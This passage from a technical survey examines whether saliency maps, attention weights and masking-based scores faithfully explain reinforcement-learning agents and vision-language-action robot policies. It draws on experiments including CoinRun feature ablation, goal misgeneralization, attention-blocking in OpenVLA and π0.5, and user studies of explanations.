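| With joint readings | 99.5% | 25.8% | Minimal |

Both lost more than 70 percentage points, but only one map showed signs of a problem. The success rates average over all five agents, while each map comes from the best one, so the mapped agents might have been unusual. But when Dai and colleagues tested their best agents with the cube in nine different positions, the agents succeeded in about 18% of attempts without joint readings and 20% with them, so the mismatch probably isn't due to the choice of agent.

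It doesn't prove that the second map was unfaithful, either. A map covers one moment of an attempt that can last up to 20 steps. If the arm is already moving towards the ball, hiding the cube may not change its next movement, although the cube could draw the arm away at another moment. The networks also had a memory, but the method altered only the current frame. Averaging the cube's saliency over many failed attempts would be a fairer comparison.

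Dai and colleagues report a second mismatch, for two kinds of Fetch agent trained with domain randomisation. The map marked the cube for the agent with joint readings but not for the agent without them, even though the second agent's success rate fell more (about 7 points, compared with 3). This is weak evidence, since the difference is small and vanished when they tested the best agents with the cube in nine positions (49% and 50% success).

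### Can the agent see its own arm?

Some of the same agents had a cue that they could not do without. To reach for a ball, an agent has to know where its arm is. The starting position varied, so agents without joint readings had to find the arm in the image. Dai and colleagues made the arm invisible to test how much each agent depended on seeing it. These are the results, with their description of the maps:

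| Robot | Domain randomisation | Joint readings | Normal success | Success with invisible arm | Saliency on the arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | No | No | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Fetch | No | Yes | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Fetch | Yes | No | 98.3% | 0% | Yes |
| Fetch | Yes | Yes | 99.7% | 2.3% | No |
| Jaco | No | No | 99.5% | 0% | Around the base |
| Jaco | No | Yes | 99.5% | 0.1% | Little |
| Jaco | Yes | No | 65.0% | 0.7% | Very faint |
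| Jaco | Yes | Yes | 99.1% | 91.6% | Little |

Some of the maps matched what the agents relied on. The second Fetch agent had accurate joint readings but apparently still depended on seeing its gripper, as its map suggested. The last Jaco agent barely needed to see its arm, and its map showed little saliency on the arm.

Other maps seem to miss the known cue. The Jaco agent with domain randomisation and no joint readings must have relied on seeing its arm, but its map at first seemed to show no saliency there. Dai and colleagues knew that the arm had to matter, and they found some hard-to-see saliency around it. Someone who didn't know this would probably have concluded that the agent ignored its arm. Two agents with joint readings also failed almost completely when the arm disappeared, although their maps had little or no saliency on it. They may have relied on seeing the arm, or, as Dai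 and colleagues acknowledge, removing it may have made the image too unfamiliar.

### Blinding a network to buzzsaws

Researchers can also test an explanation by changing the network. A team did this in 2020 with CoinRun, a platform game in which a character runs and jumps past hazards to reach a coin at the right end of the level. The coin is the only reward, and the game generates each level at random.

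Their network received a single 64 × 64 frame and had no memory. It output action probabilities and a state value, which in this game is roughly the probability of finishing the level. To explain the state value, they used integrated gradients, with a baseline of zero, to score the activations of the third of the network's five convolutional layers. Each activation has a position in the frame, so the scores can form a saliency map.

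The team then grouped the layer's channels into a few features and named them after the image patches that activated them most. One feature was for buzzsaws, one for coins and one for enemies moving left. If the network uses the buzzsaw feature to avoid buzzsaws, removing that feature should make the agent hit buzzsaws more often but leave its other skills intact.

To remove it, they edited the weights of the next layer so that it no longer received the part of the activations a that points in the feature's direction v:

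a′ = a − v(v · a) / ‖v‖²

If two channels have activations of 3 and 4, and v points along the first channel, then a′ is (0, 4). The real directions were close to single channels, so the edit was almost the same as switching one channel off.

The team tested each network on 10,000 levels and recorded the percentage that it failed because of each hazard:

| Test | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
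|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made buzzsaws about 34 times as deadly and did not measurably affect anything else, so the network was using the feature to detect buzzsaws. Removing the enemy feature had a less selective effect, perhaps because enemies can change direction.

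The test with invisible buzzsaws shows how often the agent would fail if it could not detect them at all. The edit produced (12.76 − 0.37) / (32.20 − 0.37) = 39% of the increase in failures seen in that test. Repeated edits reached about 50% before the agent's other abilities suffered. So the network could also detect buzzsaws in ways the feature did not capture. Without the invisible buzzsaws, the feature could easily have been mistaken for a complete explanation.

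The attribution explained the state value, but collisions depend on the actions. Because the edited layer feeds both outputs, the experiment confirms that the feature matters for play, but not that its score on a value map measures its importance for the next action.

### Features of a memorised level

The team also trained networks on a fixed set of 100 levels. One network finished 99.96% of those levels but only 61.81% of new ones. Its estimate of state value rose smoothly during play, as if it had memorised how much of the level remained, and the features behind this estimate centred on irrelevant background objects.

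These highlights may well be correct. With only 100 levels, the network could use the background to identify which level it is in and how far it has come. Changing the background in those levels and recording the state value would test whether it does.

Two of the researchers rated the features of networks trained on different numbers of levels. They judged about 4% to 53% of features interpretable after training on 100 levels, and 70% to 96% after training on 100,000. The ranges are wide because the two raters often disagreed. The raters also required the attribution to make sense. For instance, background objects should not be relevant. A faithful map of a network that had memorised its levels would therefore get a low rating, so the ratings measure plausibility as much as anything else. The team suggested that interpretable features arise only when training is varied enough, but called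 this highly unproven.

### The moved coin

In ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin is always next to the wall at the end, so it is hard to tell which of the two the network relies on. Suppose the state value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. One network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, while another could add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both networks would give the same value in every ordinary level, but faithful saliency maps of them would differ.

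In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels with the coin always at the end, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided hazards competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

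*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the result with agents that ran past a coin in the middle of the level. But agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find it in any position. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the usual way collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent, so an agent can evidently hit the coin often without aiming for it.

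Langosco and colleagues made gradient maps of the state value for frames at the end of the level. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. They then compared the average state value of 950 frames with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. These measurements support the maps' highlighting of the wall more than their highlighting of the coin. However, an average could hide effects that cancel out, and a gradient need not match the effect of removing the coin.

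Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The state value was highest just before the wall, so an agent seeking the highest value would have stayed there. Instead, the agent kept moving right through the wall in all 114 cases. The policy had apparently learned to move right, while the value estimate had learned to associate the wall with high value. Someone who read the value map as an explanation of the agent's behaviour would have identified the wrong goal.

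An action map might not have revealed the goal either. A policy that moves right whenever it can does not need a goal in the frame. Nothing on the screen corresponds to "right", and a faithful action map would mark the hazards and platforms that determine when the policy jumps.

Members of the same group also applied the attribution tools from 2020 to the network that the earlier team had published. In ordinary levels, the coin received positive attribution, as expected of an agent that pursues the coin. But when the group moved the coin, this network ignored it too, and the coin generally no longer received positive attribution. Several features still responded to coins, but they also responded to other things, such as buzzsaws or coloured ground. The group considered these results somewhat inconclusive.

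A member of the 2020 team agreed that the agent's behaviour was best described as heading for the end of the level, but raised several problems with the attribution results. The moved-coin levels came from a slightly different version of CoinRun. They lacked the two squares that show the character's speed in the top left corner of each frame in the original version, so the published network's input had changed in more than the coin's position.

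The group had also used the altered levels to choose the most important features and to calculate their attribution. The coin feature might still have had some attribution, but too little to be chosen. Choosing the features in ordinary levels and calculating their attribution in the altered ones would avoid this. The example images could also mislead, because they show only the strongest responses. A feature that depends only slightly on coins can have a coin in nearly all its examples. In the original network, a feature whose examples all contained buzzsaws often responded to platforms without buzzsaws.

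Even a real drop in the coin's attribution could have two causes. The lower layers might respond less to a coin in an unusual place, or the upper layers might give the same response less weight in the state value. The researcher thought both probably contributed. Measuring the coin feature's activation separately from its effect on the value could test this.

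## Do attention weights show what a robot policy relies on?

Most vision-language-action models are transformers, which compute attention weights every time they run. Papers on robot policies often present these weights as evidence of what the policy relies on, because they look like a saliency map when drawn over the camera image and take almost no extra computation. But the weights are an intermediate step, and their effect on the robot's movement depends on how the rest of the network uses them.

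### What an attention weight measures

A transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each one into a list of numbers called a token. The words of the instruction become tokens as well, and VLAs usually have further tokens from which they compute the action. In an attention layer, each token collects information from the others:

update of token i = sum over j of Aᵢⱼ × vⱼ

Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight of token i on token j, and vⱼ is the value vector, the information that token j passes on. For each token i, the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. Each layer has several units, called heads, that pass on information in parallel using different weights. An attention map typically shows the weights from the action tokens to the image patches, averaged over the heads.

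A high attention weight has little effect if the value vector is small. Suppose an action token has a weight of 0.9 on a patch of wall and 0.1 on a patch of a cup. If the wall's value vector has length 0.1 and the cup's has length 5, the wall contributes a vector of length 0.09 and the cup contributes one of length 0.5. The attention map shows the wall nine times as bright as the cup, although the cup contributes more than five times as much.

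Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, correct for this by measuring the product of weight and value vector:

eᵢⱼ = sum over layers and heads of Aᵢⱼ × (vⱼW)

share of token j = ‖eᵢⱼ‖ / (sum over all tokens k of ‖eᵢₖ‖)

W is a matrix that each head applies to its value vectors. The formula adds the vectors before measuring their length, so contributions that point in opposite directions cancel.

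Even this corrected share measures only what reaches the action token, and later layers can discard it. If the cup's contribution changes only numbers that the final layer multiplies by zero, the robot moves exactly as it would have without the cup.

Attention layers also mix information between tokens, so after the first layer, the token for a patch of wall no longer represents only the wall. If 80% of its content came from the cup next to it, an action token that puts all its attention weight on the wall token receives mostly information about the cup.

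### Information that takes another route

Experiments on two VLAs, OpenVLA and π0.5, show how much this mixing can matter. *VLA-Trace* blocked attention between chosen groups of tokens and measured success in four sets of simulated LIBERO tasks, with 200 episodes per set. These are some of the success rates in per cent:

| Policy | Blocked attention | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
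| OpenVLA | None | 58.0 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| OpenVLA | Action to image | 1.0 | 16.0 | 44.0 | 32.5 |
| OpenVLA | Action to image, and between image and words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| π0.5 | None | 93.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| π0.5 | Action to image | 0 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| π0.5 | Action to words | 39.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| π0.5 | Between image and words | 0 | 11.5 | 77.0 | 71.5 |
| π0.5 | Action to words, and between image and words | 71.5 | 10.5 | 70.5 | 46.0 |

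OpenVLA still completed 44% of the Spatial episodes when its action tokens could not attend to the image. A map of attention from the action tokens to the image would have been blank for those episodes, but the policy still relied on the image, because success fell to zero when the image and word tokens could not exchange information either. The image information the policy needed must have reached the actions through the word tokens.

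In π0.5, information also travels the other way, from the words to the image tokens. The Goal tasks all take place in the same scene, so the policy needs the instruction to select the right one. Blocking attention from the actions to the words made no difference on these tasks, which suggests that the instruction reached the actions through the image tokens. With both routes blocked, success dropped to 10.5%, about what a policy would achieve by always doing the same one of the ten tasks. A bright image patch in an attention map may therefore carry part of the instruction.

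Blocking attention can also put a network into a state that did not occur in training. On LIBERO-10, π0.5 failed every time when its image and word tokens could not exchange information, but succeeded 71.5% of the time when its action tokens also lost access to the word tokens. Since removing more information helped, the total failure probably came from word tokens in an unfamiliar state, not from missing information.

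### Earlier attention maps, and a way to check them

In 2019, two groups built attention into Atari agents so that the agents would produce their own maps. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, by Mott and colleagues, passes visual information through an attention layer before it reaches the part of the network that chooses the action. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, by Nikulin and colleagues, adds an attention module to a standard Atari network, which then played about as well as before. An attention layer that all the visual information must pass through rules out side routes like those in OpenVLA, but it does not ensure that a bright region in the map changes the action.

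*Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017) tested whether the image regions a driving network attended to affected its steering. The network used attention to turn camera images into steering commands. Kim and Canny grouped the attended parts of the road image into clusters, masked one cluster at a time and ran the network again. If masking a cluster did not change the steering, they removed that cluster from the map.

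This check removes false highlights, but it misses regions that matter but have low attention weights, because it tests only the regions the attention map highlights. Like any method that hides one part at a time, it can also remove both lane lines from the map when either one alone is enough to steer by.

### Attention maps as evidence in 2026

Some recent work on VLAs presents attention maps without such a check. In *WorldGuide*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a robot policy with the help of a second network that has learned to tell successful attempts from failures. To show how this changes the policy, they overlay the attention from action tokens to image patches on several camera images. The hotspot falls on the object the robot is handling, and they conclude that the policy bases its decisions on contact regions and not on the background.

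The overlay colours only the top 3% to 10% of the attention, so at least 90% is invisible, and much of that could lie on the background. Liu and colleagues don't mask the coloured patches to see whether the action changes. The policy's higher success rates are separate evidence that the training helped, but they don't show that attention to the object is the reason.

*VLA-Trace* measures attention more carefully. It averages the weights from the action tokens at each step and compares them with the simulator's exact outlines of the robot and the task's objects:

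| Measure | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attention on robot and objects | 58.8% | 63.3% |
| Steps with the brightest patch on robot or objects | 96.0% | 63.5% |
| Overlap of the brightest tenth of patches with robot and objects | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Overlap of the brightest tenth with objects only | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Overlap here is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Its maximum in this test is low. If the robot and objects fill 40% of the image, the brightest tenth cannot overlap them by more than 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, even if every bright patch lies inside. The share of attention on the robot and objects also has to be compared with the share of the image they cover. A 60% share of attention would be well above chance if they covered a fifth of the image, but no better than chance if they covered three fifths.

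During tasks with two parts, the bright area of the attention map moves. For example, when the instruction is to turn on the stove and put a moka pot on it, the bright area moves from the stove to the pot. This may show that the policy keeps track of the task, as *VLA-Trace* suggests. But the robot's hand also moves from the stove to the pot, so attention that only followed the hand would produce the same pattern.

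None of these measurements tests whether the policy would act differently without the marked objects. *VLA-Trace* treats overlap as an incomplete account of visual grounding and also masks parts of the image. Replacing the target objects with background cut π0.5's success rate by an average of 76 percentage points. OpenVLA's fell by 48 points when the target objects were removed and by 69 when the robot was removed. The two policies' attention overlapped the objects almost equally, even though removing the objects reduced π0.5's success much more. Masking the background lowered the average success of every policy tested, although someone looking at the maps might have dismissed the background as irrelevant.

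An attention map of the image also cannot show how much the image matters compared with other inputs. In *A Causality-aware Infer-diagnose-refine Framework for Test-time Modality Adaptation in VLA Models*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) replaced either the camera input or the robot's readings of its own position with zeros and measured how much the predicted action changed. For the policy X-VLA, the camera accounted for 29.6% of the two effects combined in LIBERO but 93.4% with a simulated Google robot, though a heat map of the image could look much the same in both settings. Most of the change in the camera's share came from the position readings, whose effect fell from 1.59 to 0.07, while the camera's effect rose only from 0.67 to 0.99.

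### The Interventional Significance Score

A more direct approach is to build the map from changes in the action. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, do this with the Interventional Significance Score, which adapts RISE's random masks to robot policies. For each camera frame they score, the method works as follows:

1. Run the policy on the intact images and record its action a*.
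2. Make a blurred copy of the images.
3. Draw a 7 × 7 grid of random ones and zeros, enlarge it to the size of the image, and use the blurred copy wherever the grid has a zero.
4. Run the policy on the result and record the squared change in the action.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with new grids, and average the changes for each pixel over the masks that hid it.

As a formula, with N masks and a probability p that a cell stays sharp, the score map is

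S = 1 / (N(1 − p)) × sum over k of ‖π(Vₖ) − a*‖² × (1 − mₖ)

Here mₖ is the k-th mask, Vₖ is the partly blurred image and π is the policy. RISE credits the visible pixels, whereas this score credits the hidden ones.

As with RISE, an irrelevant region still gets a positive score. Suppose that hiding a cup changes the action by a squared distance of 4, so the cup scores 4, and that hiding anything else has no effect. If the masks hide 30% of the image, a patch of wall scores 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, because the cup is also hidden in 30% of the masks that hide the wall. If they hide 70%, the wall scores 2.8. Zhang and colleagues use p = 0.3, but in one place they describe p as the probability of keeping a cell and in another as the masking ratio, so it is unclear whether their masks hide 30% or 70% of the image. The regions rank the same either way, but the map has much less contrast at 70%.

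Scoring a frame with 100 masks takes 5.18 seconds, about 66 times as long as running the policy once. Zhang and colleagues therefore score only some frames and interpolate the scores for the rest. They recommend the method for analysis after a run, not for monitoring a robot as it moves.

They chose 100 masks and p = 0.3 because this combination changed the action least. That is a strange criterion for a method that measures changes in the action, since a mask with no effect would score best. The number of masks should affect the precision of the average change, not its size. Yet with p = 0.3, the average change was 5.5 thousandths with 50 masks, 3.7 with 100, 4.1 with 150 and 5.3 with 200. The reported spreads, at most 0.3 thousandths, are too small to explain these differences.

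### Where the theory and the algorithm part

Zhang and colleagues support the score with a mathematical argument, but it describes a somewhat different procedure from the one their algorithm uses. In the theory, an intervention replaces one token with the average token from the training data, which is meant to keep the input close to the inputs the policy was trained on. The algorithm instead blurs random combinations of image regions. A blurred red cup is still a red blob in the right place, so blurring may hardly change the output of a policy that finds the cup by its colour.

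The paper also proves that the score, computed from random masks, is an unbiased estimate of the expected change in the action when a region is hidden along with random others. The proof does not establish whether this change measures the policy's reliance on the region.

A further step justifies the use of squared changes. Zhang and colleagues want to measure how far masking shifts the policy's distribution over actions. If that distribution is a bell curve with a fixed width σ, the shift in the usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

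D = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² / (2σ²)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average actions before and after masking. Squared change is then as good as the divergence. But π0.5, the policy they study, produces its actions by flow matching, which turns random noise into an action in several steps and can represent several distinct options.

Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left (−1) or on the right (+1) and both are equally good. If blurring a piece of wall changes the robot's choice from left to right, the squared change is 4 and the wall gets a high score, although the policy may have had the same two options throughout. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the score is invalid when several actions are equally good, and they limit their claims to tasks with one dominant way of moving.

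The squared change also combines many decisions. At each step, π0.5 predicts 16 future actions of eight numbers each, seven for the arm's joints and one for the gripper. A region that matters only for closing the gripper is therefore scored on the same map as regions that affect the arm's whole path.

### Does a map on the background predict failure?

Zhang and colleagues introduce the Nuisance Mass Ratio, which summarises a map in one number. The simulator divides each frame into the robot, the objects and surfaces needed for the task, and everything else, which they call nuisance. The ratio is the share of the highest-scoring part of the map that falls on nuisance regions. If 30 of the top 100 pixels fall there, the ratio is 0.3. They argue that it should be close to 0 for an ideal policy.

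That ideal is debatable. The examples of nuisance include shadows, but a gripper's shadow can show how high the gripper is above the table. The edges of a room can also help a policy work out the camera's position. A policy that uses such features may fail when the scene changes, but a faithful map of it should still mark them.

They fine-tuned π0.5 on 18 simulated manipulation tasks and tested it on those and 23 new ones. It succeeded in 59.1% of trials on the training tasks, 28.7% on new tasks similar to them, and 17.0% on new tasks with unfamiliar objects and movements. Each data point in their main comparison is one task under one of five random seeds, with success averaged over 25 trials. Across these points, the Nuisance Mass Ratio and the success rate correlated at −0.77, so a linear relationship accounts for about 59% of the variation in success.

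Zhang and colleagues computed the ratio for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of the map and highlighted the 10% result because it had the strongest correlation. The other correlations were also negative, so the negative relationship does not depend on that choice, but −0.77 probably somewhat overstates its strength. The 205 data points are also far from independent. On many tasks, success was identical or nearly identical under all five seeds, so the evidence is closer to 41 independent points than to 205.

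A correlation across tasks can also arise without the background causing any failures. Tasks with small objects leave more of the image as background and may be harder for other reasons. The three training tasks with a success rate of zero all demand precision: putting a ring on a peg, hanging up cups and fitting shapes into a sorter. If the maps come from the trials themselves, a failing robot may also reach odd positions in which its arm and the target take up less of the image, so failure would raise the ratio rather than result from it. Most of these explanations could be removed by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task before they diverge, or by comparing several policies on the same frames, but the study has only one policy.

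### Is the score more faithful than attention?

Zhang and colleagues compared their score with an attention map and with a map of token norms, which shows the length of each patch's token. They altered only the nuisance regions of frames from 1,000 episodes by adding texture, warping the shapes or blurring random patches. For each episode, they measured how much the map and the action changed, and correlated the two.

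| Map | Correlations under the three kinds of change |
|---|---|
| Interventional Significance Score | 0.78, 0.64, 0.72 |
| Attention | 0.64, 0.49, 0.56 |
| Token norm | 0.47, 0.33, 0.40 |

The paper does not make clear which figure belongs to which kind of change, but their score did best in all three.

This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the test measures only whether a map changes more when the action changes more. It doesn't check whether the marked regions are the ones that matter, so shifting every map ten pixels to the left would leave the correlations almost the same. The test also favors the score, because both are based on squared changes in the action. The patch test also uses the same kind of random blur masks as the score.

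The attention map in this comparison was a poor example of attention maps in general. It came from the last layer of the image encoder and showed how much attention each patch received from the other patches. The encoder runs before the model uses the instruction or computes the action, so the map would be the same for "open the jar" and "close the jar". Randomizing all the weights in the language model and the action network would not change it either. The comparison is therefore not evidence for or against the maps in *VLA-Trace* or *WorldGuide*, which show attention from the action tokens.

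The test is easy to pass, since a map with no access to the action reached a correlation of 0.64, as high as the lowest result for the Interventional Significance Score. Larger changes to an image disturb both the encoder and the action, which alone can produce a correlation.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues added noise to the nuisance regions and selected the 200 episodes in which the action changed least. They reasoned that a good map should stay the same in these episodes. The token norm was the most stable, with a similarity of 0.999 between the maps before and after, compared with 0.995 for their score and 0.959 for attention. But stability is a poor guide to faithfulness, since a map that never changed would score 1, and the token norm was the least faithful of the three by their other test.

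They nevertheless call their score the best overall because they consider both stability and how little the action changes, and the action changed more for the token norm (0.011 against 0.002). But that change depends on the policy and the noise, not on the map drawn afterwards, so all three methods should have had the same value on the same episodes with the same noise.

### Masking the regions that a map marks

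A more convincing comparison would hide the regions that each map marks and check which map's regions matter most to the policy. Yao, Ding and colleagues (2026) did this in *Explaining Navigation Decisions* for policies that follow written directions through simulated buildings. These policies receive earlier camera frames along with the current one, so when the instruction is to walk past a pool table and stop at a television, the reason for stopping may be in a frame from a few steps earlier.

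Their map starts from attention but multiplies each weight by a gradient:

M(i, j) = sum over layers and heads of α × max(0, Aᵢⱼ × ∂F/∂Aᵢⱼ)

Aᵢⱼ is the attention from word i to patch j, F is the logit of the chosen action, and α gives more weight to heads with steeper gradients. The gradient is small if patch j has a small value vector or if later layers don't use the information it passes on, so the gradient addresses two of the weaknesses of plain attention, but it does not undo the mixing of tokens.

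Yao and colleagues then estimate each frame's stage in the instruction from the average position of the words it is linked to. They use frames from a similar stage to adjust the current map, and a filter to remove isolated bright patches. The average can mislead, because a frame linked equally to the first and last words gets the same value as one linked only to the middle.

To test a map, they mask the regions it marks and measure the drop in the log-probability of the chosen action. They then subtract the average drop for random masks. If the probability of stopping falls from 80% to 40% when the marked regions are masked, the drop is ln(0.8 / 0.4) = 0.69. If random masks lower it to 70%, their drop is 0.13, and the map scores 0.56. The subtraction removes some of the effect of masking itself. Zhang and colleagues did not attempt this correction. As in the insertion test, the random masks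 should resemble the marked regions in size and shape.

These are the scores for the policy NaVILA on two sets of instructions, multiplied by 100:

| Map | R2R | RxR |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | 31.98 | 28.46 |
| Grad-CAM | 17.66 | 27.83 |
| TAM | 14.92 | 23.32 |
| DEX-AR | 14.54 | 21.13 |

TAM and DEX-AR are methods for explaining the words that a vision-language model writes. On R2R, masking the regions marked by the new method left the action's probability about 27% lower than masking random regions did, compared with 16% for Grad-CAM. On RxR, the figures were about 25% for the new method and 24% for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM has also been used on robot policies. *Beyond performance* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2025) adapted it to study why the robot model Octo did badly in simulation.

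Using instruction stages, the method's distinctive idea, contributed little to these scores. On R2R, attention multiplied by gradients scored 26.61 without any refinement. Adjusting for stages alone raised this to 27.81, the filter alone to 30.82, and both together to 31.98. Yao and colleagues also report an overall score that combines this test with the overlap between the map and objects relevant to the instruction. On RxR, the new method's clear lead in overall score comes almost entirely from the overlap, which measures plausibility.

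### Encoded instructions that do not control the action

Masking can show that a region matters, but a VLA is also supposed to act on its instruction. Jiang and colleagues tested this by naming a different object in the instruction while leaving the scene unchanged. The newly named object was always visible and within reach. They recorded which object the robot clearly moved towards or tried to handle, as a percentage of trials:

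| Setting | Policy | Newly named object | Original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0 | 86.5 |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3 | 96.5 |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5 | 98.3 |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8 | 96.3 |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8 | 80.8 |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2 | 94.2 |

In training, each scene nearly always had the same target, so the policies could succeed by recognising the scene. FastWAM and LingBot-VA also learn to predict future camera images, but they still did not follow the instruction.

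Jiang and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on the internal activations of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and these identified the newly named object almost perfectly. This accuracy is less surprising given that the classifiers used the instruction tokens, which start out as the words that name the object. The result shows that the networks don't erase the name, but it doesn't show that the name reaches the action tokens. After fine-tuning, differences between instruction tokens in both models depended more on the scene and less on the named object than before.

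Jiang and colleagues then used their corrected attention measure to estimate how much the instruction contributes to the action. For π0.5, the instruction's share was 25.6% to 27.9% across the four sets of LIBERO tasks, about 1.7% in another simulator, RoboTwin, and 9.7% on the real robot. They call these contributions weak and suggest that this helps explain the failures.

Their own results show that the instruction's share of attention is a poor guide to its effect. They also replaced whole instructions with random sentences. In the LIBERO Goal tasks, this cut the success of π0.5 by 88%, from 98.0% to 11.7%. In the Long tasks, it cut success by only 15%, from 92.4% to 78.6%, although the instruction's share was about the same. In RoboTwin, where the share was tiny, success fell by about a third. Some of the harm may come from the strangeness of a random sentence, but that would not explain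 why success fell so much more in the Goal tasks, where the policy cannot work out what to do from the scene alone. The share may also miss part of the instruction's influence, because the blocking experiments in *VLA-Trace* suggest that in π0.5 the instruction can reach the actions through the image tokens.

In one example, a plain attention map did match the robot's behaviour. When Jiang and colleagues changed the instruction from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, the attention from the target words stayed on the tomato sauce, and π0.5 picked it up. They do not claim that the attention caused the mistake. One could test this by manually shifting the attention weights to the BBQ sauce, with the image and instruction unchanged, and checking whether the gripper moves to it instead.

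## Does a map that looks sensible to people deserve more trust?

People mostly check a saliency map by looking at whether it marks what they expected. *Advantage Actor-Critic with Reasoner* (2023), for example, draws a separate map for each purpose an agent's action may have. It cites the broader maps for "hovering" as evidence in the maps' favour, because one would expect them from an agent that hovers. Such agreement shows that a map is plausible. It is evidence of faithfulness only if the policy works the way the viewer expects, which is usually what the viewer wanted to find out.

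### When the policy takes a shortcut

A faithful map can look wrong when the policy takes a shortcut, such as relying on the background of a memorised CoinRun level. In *Neural Distillation as a State Representation Bottleneck in Reinforcement Learning*, Guillet, Wilson and colleagues (2022) tested a simpler case in which they controlled every input. Agents had to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. Three numbers fully describe the pendulum, but the agents received 30. Ten of the extra numbers were weighted sums of the real three, and the weights changed only between levels. Agents trained on a single level learned the task, but the gradients of their outputs showed that they depended on these sums as well as on the real variables.

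Suppose that a policy should output x, and that an extra input z always equals x/2 in one level. A policy that outputs 2z behaves identically to one that outputs x in that level. In another level, where z equals −x/2, the policy that uses z outputs −x, the opposite of what it should. Faithful maps would mark x for the policy that uses x and z for the policy that uses z. A viewer who expects x would reject the map that marks z, although it correctly shows the dependence that causes the failure. The same viewer would accept both maps from a method that ignored the network and always marked x.

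Even a faithful map that marks the right inputs does not guarantee a robust policy. Guillet and colleagues trained another network to imitate agents from several levels. With only four levels, its gradients already concentrated on the three real variables, but its scores on new levels kept improving as the researchers added more levels.

### Do maps help people understand an agent?

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested 124 people with no AI training. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to choose one of four objects to attack at each decision. One group saw only the game, one also saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, and one saw both. The reward bars split each action's Q-value into six parts, such as the expected points from damaging an enemy fort. To make the maps, the researchers changed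 one property of an object, such as its health, and measured how much a bar changed. They told participants that the maps were "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall".

At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. People who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). Seeing reward bars, with or without maps, made a significant difference (p = 0.012). The same comparison for maps was not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.086).

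The descriptions suggest that people learned different things from the two explanations. Eight participants noticed that the agent greatly overestimated the risk of hitting its own side, and all eight had seen the reward bars. Fifteen noticed that the agent behaved differently when close to death, and ten of them had seen maps. But about half of all participants had seen maps, so a split at least this favourable to maps would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

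Participants also predicted the agent's target before each of 14 decisions, and no group improved. When the agent's choice was counter-intuitive, no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing, though an explanation would have been most useful there. One of these choices depended on the agent's own health. Everyone who saw only reward bars got it wrong, while some who saw both the bars and the saliency maps used the maps to get it right. In three other decisions, people with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best. The extra information probably overwhelmed the group with both, since they ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

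An earlier experiment in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* also found that people predicted a Pac-Man agent's behaviour equally well from object saliency maps and from plain screenshots, although they could match the maps to the game scenes they came from.

A single map may show too little to convey an agent's strategy. In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz, André and Amir therefore added maps to summaries of an agent's play. Some participants saw moments likely to occur in a game of Pac-Man, while others saw moments that an algorithm had picked as important from the spread of the Q-values. Each kind of summary came with or without maps. To measure whether participants trusted the right agent, the researchers asked them to compare two agents' performance. They also asked participants to reflect on an agent's strategy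 and measured their satisfaction with the explanations.

Showing participants important moments improved their results on both tasks and made them more satisfied. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference to performance in most cases, although some evidence suggested that the maps helped participants identify what information an agent relied on. The lack of improvement may be partly due to how the maps were made. They came from the selective form of relevance propagation, which had failed to distinguish between actions in the team's own randomisation test.

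A follow-up, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), replaced the maps with reward bars. It argues that the bars represent the agent's decision faithfully because the agent adds up the numbers they show to choose an action, whereas a saliency method analyses the agent after training.

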